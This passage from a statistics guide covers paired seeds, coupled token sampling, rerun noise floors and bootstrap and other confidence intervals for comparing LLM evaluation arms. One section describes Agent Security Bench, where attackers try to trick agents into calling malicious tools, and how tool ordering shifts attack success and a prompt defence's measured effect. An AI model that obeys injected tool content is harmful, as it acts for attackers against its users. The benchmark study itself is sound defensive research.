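Both intervals in each row come from the same 44 runs, so the estimates are identical and only the way the error is calculated differs. Three of the four intervals exclude zero with pairing, and none do without it. The result for GDP is the closest to a flat curve. Pairing makes its interval ten times narrower, and Sharma concludes that the basic income has little effect on output. But Sharma didn't declare a margin, so the interval can't show whether a loss of 310,000 per head in the simulator's units would be negligible.

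Correlations this high may be unusual. Sharma suggests that each run settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one, whether or not the government can pay a basic income. When a language model answers 500 separate questions, no comparable single event shifts the whole result.

If the correlation is negative, the last term of the identity changes sign and sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise. Sharma mentions this as a limitation, and none of the reported correlations were negative, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose a model is guessing between two options, and its sampler picks the first-listed option when a random number is below 0.5. If the baseline prompt lists the right option first and the treatment prompt lists it second, every shared number makes one arm right and the other wrong. The variance of the difference is then 1, compared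 with 0.5 if each arm drew its own numbers.

If sharing seeds makes the arms' scores negatively correlated, the paired interval is still valid, but it is wider than it would have been with separate seeds. An interval that treats the arms as independent would be too narrow. The team can compute the correlation from a pilot and should do this separately for each score, because sharing seeds may help with accuracy but not with cost or answer length.

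### Sharing the noise inside a language model's sampler

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out how to share random draws between language models. At each step of an answer, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The sampler then adds a separate random noise value to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model computed. In coupled generation, both arms use the same noise values at the same step, then draw new shared values for the next step.

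Suppose the right answer to a question is the single word "Paris", and reading more passages raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Word | Shared noise | k = 4: probability | k = 4: sum | k = 16: probability | k = 16: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.7 | −0.16 |
| Lyon | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.2 | −0.51 |
| Nice | −0.3 | 0.1 | −2.60 | 0.1 | −2.60 |

With these noise values, the baseline picks Lyon and the k = 16 arm picks Paris. On this question, any noise that makes the baseline pick Paris also makes the k = 16 arm pick it, because Paris is the word whose probability grew by the largest factor. Over many draws, the k = 16 arm is right and the baseline is wrong 10% of the time, and the reverse never happens.

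With separate noise, only the k = 16 arm is right 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time, and only the baseline is right 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. The average difference is still 10 points. Coupling changes only which answers are paired, so each arm's average score stays the same. But it reduces how often the arms disagree from 46% of draws to 10%, and the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that coupling reduces the variance in two simple situations: when the answer is one of two single tokens, and when it can be any single token and the two models are similar enough. In their benchmark tests, coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to compare two small Llama models on college computer science questions with the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version. For very different models, the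 scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

Arms that differ only in retrieval depth suit this method well because they use the same model and therefore share a vocabulary, as coupling requires. Coupling takes no extra computation. With a suitable sampler, such as the default in the PyTorch software library, the evaluator just runs both arms with the same seed. Identical answers can also save grading, since they contribute nothing to the difference between the arms. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes a method that identifies which scores a comparison needs before any grading is done.

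Coupling can change the result when the score is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one preferred and one worse answer.

| | Chance of the preferred answer, prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% (last) | 5.3% (first) |
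| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (last) |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

More samples wouldn't remove this disagreement, because a win rate counts only wins, and shared noise turns many chance wins and losses into ties. In the example, wins minus losses would rank the models the same way under both methods, with model 1 first. This ranking matches how often each model gives the preferred answer (70%, 69% and 69.5%). When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 real prompts, a Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first with separate noise, but only the original came first with shared noise. A team that grades a sweep by head-to-head comparisons should therefore report wins, losses and ties, and say whether the arms shared their noise.

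### When the random draws fall out of step

Using the same seed gives both arms the same list of random numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that they use each number for the same purpose. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a simulated epidemic involving two people. The program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 is infected. If person 1 is infected, it uses the second to set the length of the incubation period and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected. If vaccination protects person 1, the program skips the incubation period and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 may then be infected in one run and not in the other, even though nothing about person 2 has changed.

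Most programs that draw random numbers from a single list have this weakness. For example, if question 1 takes 20 tokens in the k = 4 arm and 25 in the k = 16 arm, the two arms will use different random numbers on question 2 and every later question. Sharing seeds then no longer helps, even though the log shows the same seeds for both arms.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) partly fixes this by giving each kind of decision its own list of random numbers, but an extra draw still shifts all later draws of the same kind. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event, so earlier draws don't affect it. For the retrieval assistant, the label could consist of the question's identifier and the token's position in the answer. It must not include k, because then each arm would get different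 random numbers.

Including the question's identifier in the seed also prevents every question in a pass from getting the same noise. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured the effect of sharing a seed on multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5-7B. With one seed per pass, the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied from pass to pass by 11.8 times as much as they would if the questions were independent. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. The number of correct answers was not unusually variable, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, but they would not cancel this way on a test whose right answers were mostly "A".

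Buffalo and colleagues also describe a test that adds a treatment that does nothing, such as a vaccine with no effect. If the results differ from the baseline, the random draws no longer match. The team can do the same with a dummy retrieval step that uses random numbers and returns nothing. Identical results don't prove that the draws always match, since the dummy may not trigger every branch of the program.

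Even correctly labelled draws become much less useful once two answers diverge. After one arm writes "Lyon" and the other "Paris", the models continue from different texts and compute different probabilities, so the same noise no longer leads to the same choice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the arms then still share exactly the same noise but no longer benefit from it. The problem is worse with another common sampler, which lines up the tokens' probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks the token where a single random number falls. A small change in the probability of the first token on the scale moves the boundaries of all the tokens after it.

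The divergence matters most for agents, which take many steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that scores on a tool-use test were stable across seeds on single-turn tasks but varied by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks, because an early difference changes the later tool calls.

An agent's environment may have its own randomness, such as a tool that sometimes fails. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, shared these failures between runs while leaving the model's own sampling independent. The label for each draw contains the tool, the record the agent asks for, and the number of times it has asked. It leaves out the wording of the request, so an agent can't escape a failure by rephrasing. If the environment accounts for a fraction λ of the variance in the score, sharing its draws reduces the variance of the difference between two runs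 by that fraction. Sakib warns that this works only for randomness the experimenter controls, which usually excludes a live website or a provider's servers.

### Hosted models and server load

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and expect identical answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed why hosted models don't behave this way. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions for each request. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

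Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The lab then rewrote the server's calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

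Evaluators who run their own models can accept that tradeoff, but users of hosted models mostly can't. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, reports that hosted services still don't guarantee identical output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six agent systems and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at temperature zero.

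Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between a third and 1 across the questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question where that chance was above 50% right and scores 75%. Its repeated answers now agree, but the evaluation is measuring a different system. If users will run the assistant at another temperature, the team should evaluate it at that temperature and average over several runs.

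### Measuring the rerun floor

The simplest way to measure how much a system varies by itself is to run the baseline twice, changing nothing, and calculate the share of questions whose score changes. This share is called the rerun floor. Suppose the assistant uses a hosted model that accepts no seed. It gets 350 of 500 questions right in the first run and 348 in the second, with 11 changing from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. The rerun floor is 20 / 500 = 4%, although the overall score fell by only 0.4 points.

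Published floors vary widely. When Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeated identical runs of a security test on two hosted models in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, 13.8% of the results changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found an overall floor of 5.4%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 10.9%. A team therefore has to measure its own floor rather than borrow one from another paper.

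The floor can also depend on how many requests the team sends at once. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested an unchanged model at temperature zero on 200 mathematics problems. With 64 simultaneous requests, 16 results changed between two runs. With one request at a time, 4 changed. Three repetitions of another comparison gave floors of 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5%, so any single estimate of the floor is uncertain. In our example, 20 changes in 500 questions are compatible with a true floor of about 2.5% to 6%. The team should run the second baseline at the same load as the sweep and mix its requests with those of the other arms, so that a temporary server problem doesn't affect only one arm.

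With the floor, the team can tell whether the 12.6% discordance between k = 4 and k = 16 is more than run-to-run variation. If the baseline gets a question right with probability p and the k = 16 arm with probability q, and their draws are independent, the chance that the two disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The terms in square brackets are the two arms' rerun floors on that question. Averaged over all questions, the discordance rate is therefore the average of the two floors plus the average squared change in the probability of a right answer. If the k = 16 arm also has a floor of 4%, the excess is 12.6 − 4 = 8.6%. Changing k would produce the same excess if it turned 43 of the 500 questions from certain successes into certain failures or the reverse. Retrieval depth clearly affects the answers, and average accuracy stays flat because gains and losses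 cancel.

A discordance rate close to the floor, however, doesn't show that a setting has no effect. If k raised the chance of success on every question from 50% to 60%, the score would rise by 10 points, but the discordance rate would be only 1 point above the average of the two floors. The formula also applies only to independent draws, because sharing noise is meant to lower the discordance rate.

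*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) makes this kind of correction for an agent that answers questions from a changing collection of documents. After subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs, it found that changing the collection altered the meaning of the answers on 10.25% more questions in one benchmark. Forty questions had answers that were stable across repeated runs but changed with the collection. For 35 of them, none of the answers matched the key, so right-or-wrong grading showed no change, and a rerun floor based on scores would miss such changes too.

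The team can also use the floor to work out how much sharing seeds could help. The paired differences have a variance of 0.126. Run-to-run noise contributes half of each arm's floor to this, or 0.04 in total. The remaining 0.086 comes from questions that respond differently to k, which sharing seeds cannot change. Perfectly shared noise could therefore reduce the standard error from 1.59 points to 1.31 at best. Running both arms ten times on the same questions would reduce it to 1.34, while one run on 5,000 questions of the same kind would reduce it to 0.50. For this assistant, new questions would help much more than new seeds, if the team can get them. Reducing run-to-run noise would matter more for an agent whose results change on a quarter of its tasks from run to run.

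### What one pinned seed hides

If a system runs on the team's own machines with everything fixed, the rerun floor can be exactly zero. The result still depends on chance, because the team is repeating a single random draw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes such results as precise estimates for one arbitrary configuration.

Bounite and Iklassov found an example in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an attacker can trick an AI agent into using a malicious tool. The benchmark has 400 cases, and its score is the share of attacks that succeed. It stores each agent's tools in a Python set. Each time Python starts, it normally picks a random number, called the hash seed, that affects the order in which it lists a set's members. The hash seed therefore determines whether the agent sees the malicious tool near the top or bottom of its list.

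All seven agents that Bounite and Iklassov ran themselves gave identical results every time with the same hash seed on the same server. With a different hash seed, up to 17% of an agent's results changed, but its overall score moved by at most 5 points because the changes mostly cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of the results changed between two seeds and the score stayed at 8.2%. Bounite and Iklassov traced the cause by comparing the same case under different seeds 20,770 times. The result never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where the tools were in the same order.

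This hidden choice can change a result by as much as the effect under study. One defence against the attacks repeats the user's task after every tool result. It appeared to lower the attacks' success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another. An evaluator who pinned either seed would have got a reproducible result, with no sign that the other seed would give a different one.

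Putting the tools in a fixed order makes the result repeatable, but the order can favour one outcome in every case. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tools by name, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, and when they reversed the order, only 118 did. The malicious tools' names begin with a capital letter, so sorting by name puts them before the harmless tools, whose names are in lower case.

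They fixed this by shuffling the tools separately for each case, using a recorded random key, and repeating the whole evaluation with several keys. After this change, the hash seed no longer affected any result. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the defence under the same eight new keys. Under every key, the attacks succeeded less often with the defence, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016). Using the same keys in both arms mattered because the choice of keys alone could change the success rate. Without any defence, the average success rate under one group of six keys was 1.6 points higher than under another.

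A retrieval assistant may have similar hidden choices, such as how it orders passages with equal relevance scores, which examples appear in its prompt, and exactly how its instructions are worded. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning typically produced a standard deviation 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning the same prompt did. The team should list these choices, vary the ones it doesn't care about, and use the same variations in every arm.

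Both arms should use the same seeds, and many of them. Sharing seeds cancels any effect a seed has equally on both arms. It doesn't cancel an interaction, where the effect of k is larger under some seeds than others, and only more seeds can average that out. Repeating a run under one seed doesn't help much. By Sakib's formula for estimating an average score, if randomness in the environment accounts for half the variance, eight runs that share that randomness give only about as much information as 1.8 independent runs.

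For a small effect, Bounite and Iklassov suggest at least eight keys. The team could number eight passes and derive the random draws for each question from the pass number and the question's identifier. Running all five values of k in every pass would then take 20,000 answers. If that is too many, the team can test fewer values of k or use more questions with fewer runs of each. It should save the score for every combination of pass, question and arm, because the interval has to account for variation across both seeds and questions (see "Computing the paired bootstrap interval").

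## Computing the paired bootstrap interval

The k = 16 arm scored 0.6 points higher than the baseline, and the standard-error formula gave a 95% interval from −2.5 to +3.7 for the difference. The bootstrap produces the same interval by simulation, using only the saved scores. Its advantage is that almost the same program works when questions come in groups, when each question has several runs, or when the score isn't an average.

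### The algorithm

The bootstrap draws new test sets from the 500 questions, treating them as a stand-in for all the questions the team might have asked.

1. For each question, subtract the baseline's score from the treatment's score. The example has 33 differences of +1, 30 of −1 and 437 of 0.
2. Average the differences. The result is 3/500, or +0.6 points.
3. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement. Some questions will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
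4. Average the differences of the drawn questions and save the result. A draw with 36 gains and 27 losses gives +1.8 points.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 saved averages.
6. Sort the saved averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

In the example, the saved averages have a standard deviation of about 1.59 points, and the interval runs from roughly −2.5 to +3.7. One question is worth 0.2 points, so the endpoints from an actual run will be nearby multiples of 0.2, such as −2.6 and +3.8.

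*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 draws for routine use, and more if the result is borderline. With 1,000 draws, the ends of the interval move noticeably each time you rerun the bootstrap. Extra draws make the ends steadier but add no information about the assistant.

The program must use the same drawn questions for both arms. Drawing a separate set for each arm discards the pairing and widens the interval to −5.1 to +6.3, the interval for two independent samples.

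### Percentile and BCa intervals

Step 6 produces a percentile interval, which works well for right-or-wrong scores on many questions but less well when the differences are skewed. For example, if the score is cost, a few very long answers may account for much of it. A sample with too few of these answers will underestimate both the average and its uncertainty, so the interval should extend further towards high costs than the percentile method allows.

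The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same saved averages but reads off different percentiles. The lower end is at the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(−1.96) is 2.5%. The value z₀ is zero if half the saved averages lie below the observed one, and a measures skewness, usually by recomputing the average with each question left out in turn. If both are zero, the formula gives the ordinary percentiles.

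In the example, z₀ is close to zero (counting ties as half) and a is about 0.0006, so the two intervals are practically the same. The job-search company Indeed published a simulation on its engineering blog in July 2026 in which BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy and a small improvement for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. BCa also doesn't solve the small-sample problem because, as Hesterberg points out, it doesn't correct intervals that are too narrow.

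### What to resample

A bootstrap simulates repeating the study, so the team should resample whatever would be different next time. Resampling questions shows how much the result might change with other questions of the same kind.

If the questions come in groups, the team should resample whole groups. Suppose the 500 questions come from 50 documents, with ten questions each. A badly scanned document may make all its questions respond to k in the same way, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. The team should draw 50 documents with replacement and keep all the questions from each. If the paired differences within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of

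√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) = √1.9 ≈ 1.38

from 1.59 points to about 2.19. The interval then runs from −3.7 to +4.9, and the 500 questions are worth about 263 independent ones.

In Miller's measurements, this correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. These factors apply to a single arm's score. The correction may be smaller for a difference between arms, because a passage that is hard for both arms lowers both scores.

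Resampling at the wrong level can make a 95% interval miss the true score most of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of computer-use agents, with repeated runs nested inside environment configurations and configurations nested inside scenarios. Resampling only the runs produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%.

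If each question gets its own random draws, resampling questions accounts for that randomness because it is already part of each question's difference. But some randomness affects every question at once, such as the seed used to train a model or the order in which an agent sees its tools. Resampling questions can't show how the result would change with a different seed or order.

Resampling the training seeds as well as the households can change the conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on sensor data from people's homes and tested whether a longer record changed how much the models captured about people's current behaviour. In one comparison between households, their measure rose by 0.0037. When they averaged over five training seeds and resampled only the households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which looked like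 a real effect. When they also resampled the seeds, it ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported a null result.

Mahmood and colleagues estimate that leaving out the seeds usually narrows their intervals by about a fifth, but in this case including them more than doubled the width. Two larger declines in the same study, of 0.017 and 0.021, remained clear. The null result is best read as unresolved because its interval includes an increase of 0.0128, not much smaller than those declines.

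To resample both questions and seeds, the team can put the paired differences in a table with one row per question and one column per seed, draw rows and columns with replacement, and average the cells where they meet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) used this method with five seeds. It drew the same rows for both arms but different columns, because its seeds weren't paired. A team that shares seeds between arms should draw the same columns too.

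### More questions or more repeats

In its simulation, Indeed compared five ways of bootstrapping repeated runs. The simulated model had a true accuracy of 70%, and each trial had 200 questions. Indeed ran 2,000 trials of each method and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

| Runs per question | What the bootstrap draws | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
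| 5 | Questions, then one run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| 5 | Questions, keeping all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| 5 | Questions, then five runs of each with replacement | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| 5 | Questions, scoring only the most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

In Indeed's simulation, each question had its own independent runs. Resampling questions while keeping each question's five runs together gave the narrowest interval and nearly the right coverage. Resampling the runs as well made the interval too wide, because the differences between questions' averages already include the random variation between runs. This doesn't contradict Mahmood and colleagues, because each of their seeds affected every household.

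The last method failed because picking the most common of several answers improves accuracy, so it measured a different system from one that answers once. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of being right on each run, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. The method is correct only for a team that will combine answers in the same way for its users.

Indeed also gives a formula for choosing between more questions and more repeats. With N questions, r runs of each, and a variance of σ² for a single run's paired difference, the standard error is

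√( σ² / N × (1 + (r − 1)ρ) / r )

Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions rather than run-to-run noise. In the retrieval example, questions contribute 0.086 of the total variance of 0.126, so ρ is about 0.68. This is why adding new questions would improve this assistant's evaluation much more than repeating the existing ones.

The value of ρ varies widely. Indeed gave five models MMLU-Pro questions, asking them either to reason step by step or to answer directly, and ran each prompt five times. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, ρ was 0.89, and five runs made the interval only 3% narrower than one run did. For Qwen 3 8B, ρ was 0.02, and five runs made the interval 54% narrower.

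This difference helps interpret a flat curve. If a setting has almost no effect on any question, nearly all disagreement between the arms is noise, so ρ is close to zero and repeating each question ten times helps nearly as much as writing ten times as many questions. If large gains on some questions cancel large losses on others, ρ is high and only new questions will help much. Indeed suggests starting with three or five runs, partly because repeats make it possible to estimate ρ.

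One of Indeed's comparisons gave a flat and precise result. Step-by-step prompting changed Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions by −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +0.2. Before concluding that the prompt doesn't matter, an evaluator should check how long the answers were. The model scored 94.4% even with the direct prompt, so it may have reasoned at length with both prompts.

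### Too few seeds or groups

The percentile interval is too narrow when there are few units to resample, because it underestimates the spread by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of units, and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Hesterberg therefore calls the bootstrap's reputation as a method for small samples backward. For normally distributed differences, Hesterberg's figures imply that a 95% interval covers the true value about 85% of the time with 5 units, 90% with 10, and 93% with 20.

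With three paired seeds, the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three differences with replacement, and one of them draws the lowest difference three times. That draw has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% the interval cuts off at the lower end, so the interval starts at the lowest difference. By the same reasoning, it ends at the highest. If the differences come from a symmetric distribution, each is equally likely to fall above or below the distribution's centre. All three fall on the same side one time in four, so the interval covers the centre only 75% of the time.

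More draws can't make up for having few seeds. *RUBRIC* (2026) points out that five seeds give only 126 distinct resamples. Having few groups causes the same problem. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) drew thousands of resamples, but its prompts used only three or four sentence templates, so it reported two intervals, one that resampled the templates and one that did not.

Small samples of seeds also mislead in practice. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared results from three seeds with those from 100, and several patterns in the three-seed results disappeared or reversed.

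A team with few seeds can use a t interval, which is wider to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread, or Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.86th and 99.14th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th for ten units. Hesterberg finds that coverage is still poor with five units, so running more seeds is the better remedy. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran as many as 60 paired seeds to measure differences of one or two points between ways of training a language model. They also checked their main comparisons by resampling both seeds and test problems.

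### Du's protocol for small improvements

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a strict rule for researchers who can do only a few training runs. They train the baseline and the new version from the same seeds and compute a BCa interval from the paired differences. They then run a sign-flip test, which assumes that, without a real effect, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. The test flips the signs in every combination, or in a random sample of them, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Du allows a claim of improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

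Du tried this with three seeds on two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and a version with unreliable training labels (CIFAR-10N), and on AG News, where a model sorts headlines by topic. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Test and change | Average difference | BCa 95% interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, identical arms | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
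| CIFAR-10, small | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, small | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, medium | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, identical arms | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News, small | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, medium | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

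The rule never detected an improvement, and with three seeds it couldn't have. Three seeds give only eight combinations of signs, and the observed one and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The values of 0.24 come from testing random combinations. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with five the smallest p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is still too high. A team needs at least six seeds, which lower the minimum to 0.031.

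This caution is justified for someone who wants to announce an improvement. Five of the six BCa intervals for real changes exclude zero, but intervals from three seeds are unreliable. For example, the interval for the medium change on CIFAR-10N is 0.35 to 1.41. Du also reports a single-run difference of 0.66 for this change. If that run is one of the three pairs, the other figures imply that the highest difference was about 1.8, which is outside the interval. A t interval from the same three differences would run from about −0.9 to +2.8. Without a second test, researchers would often announce gains that later runs don't confirm.

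The same caution is harmful when someone wants to show that a setting has no effect. Du chose changes that were expected to help, and all six average differences were positive, so some of the gains are probably real. A test that can't detect any of them would also give "no significant effect" for a setting that adds 5 points. Du recommends treating such results as inconclusive, but a researcher who wants a flat result could follow the protocol exactly with three seeds and be certain of getting one.

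Du also presents the two comparisons of identical arms as evidence that the protocol doesn't produce false improvements. This evidence is weak because both arms trained the same model from the same seeds, so every difference had to be zero. Giving the identical arms different seeds would have tested the claim.

### Intervals with no width

If every paired difference is zero, every resample also averages zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 no matter how uncertain the true effect is. *Scoring What Matters* notes that a t interval can also have zero width, while intervals based on the range of possible scores keep some width.

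Suppose the team has ruled out a broken setting or a cache and still finds no difference on any of the 500 questions. If changing k altered the result on 0.6% of all such questions, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.994^500 is about 0.05. The team can therefore be reasonably confident that the discordance rate is below 0.6%. The difference in accuracy can't exceed the discordance rate, so it is at most 0.6 points in either direction.

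An interval can also collapse around a value other than zero. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for another measurement when they need one to answer a physics question. One model, Pixtral, had enough evidence in 50.0% of its decisions, with an interval from 50.0% to 50.0%. Half the decisions in each group of related problems needed no further measurement, and Pixtral nearly always stopped without asking for one. Each group therefore had the same score, so resampling the groups didn't change the result.

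A less obvious failure occurs when all the discordant questions favour the same arm. Suppose the k = 16 arm gains four questions and loses none. No resample can average below zero, and fewer than 2.5% of resamples leave out all four questions, so the percentile interval runs from +0.2 to +1.6 points. This appears to show an effect, but if the arms were equally accurate, four discordant questions would all favour the same arm one time in eight. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats a bound at zero as an artefact in such cases and reports another kind of interval. In the paper's simulations of rare events, which used 110 cases from 56 problems, the 95% percentile interval contained a true rate of 3% only about 80% of the time.

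### Bootstrap, normal-theory and Bayesian intervals

Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for most evaluations. With many questions, the central limit theorem makes the average difference approximately normal, so the standard-error formula is enough. Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and scores. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five runs, the normal formula had 94.7% coverage and the bootstrap had 95.2%, with almost identical widths. But Indeed still prefers the bootstrap because it also handles skewed costs and unusual scores without a new formula.

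Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal formula usually gives intervals that are much too narrow for smaller evaluations. They recommend the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Bayesian or other frequentist methods for those with fewer than a few hundred. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the evaluation, and update it with the results. Given that prior, the true difference has a 95% probability of being inside the resulting interval.

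Replacing the normal formula with the bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested 95% intervals for paired right-or-wrong scores on synthetic data and on samples from real benchmark results.

| Method | Invented data, 15 items | Invented data, 100 items | Real data, 15 items | Real data, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
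| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Bayesian paired method | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Arawjo advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items. The bootstrap does less badly on real data than on the invented data, because the invented data deliberately included extreme cases, such as two arms whose disagreements nearly all favor the same arm. For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval over the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues, because the Bonett–Price interval has better coverage in the worst cases and the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

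The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the data, then applies the normal-approximation formula, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width. The following intervals are for 500 independent questions and are in percentage points. The Bayesian ones assume that every combination of gains, losses and unchanged results was equally plausible beforehand.

| Method | 33 gains, 30 losses | 4 gains, no losses | No gains or losses |
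|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | −2.5 to +3.7 | +0.02 to +1.6 | 0 to 0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | about −2.5 to +3.7 | +0.2 to +1.6 | 0 to 0 |
| Bonett–Price | −2.6 to +3.7 | −0.2 to +1.8 | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Bayesian | −2.5 to +3.7 | −0.04 to +1.9 | −0.6 to +0.6 |

With 63 discordant questions, the choice of method makes no practical difference. It matters when discordant questions are rare, which can happen even in a large evaluation if the setting rarely changes whether an answer is correct. The team should then use Bonett–Price or a Bayesian method. But if the questions come from 50 documents, the team should bootstrap over documents instead, because both alternatives assume independent questions. An interval that is too narrow is especially dangerous when claiming no effect, because it fits inside the margin too easily.

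### Testing the whole curve

So far, the interval compares one treatment with the baseline, but the sweep has four treatments. In each resample, the team should draw one set of questions and use it for all five arms, which preserves the relationships between their results. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) resamples seeds the same way, drawing each seed together with every arm's results.

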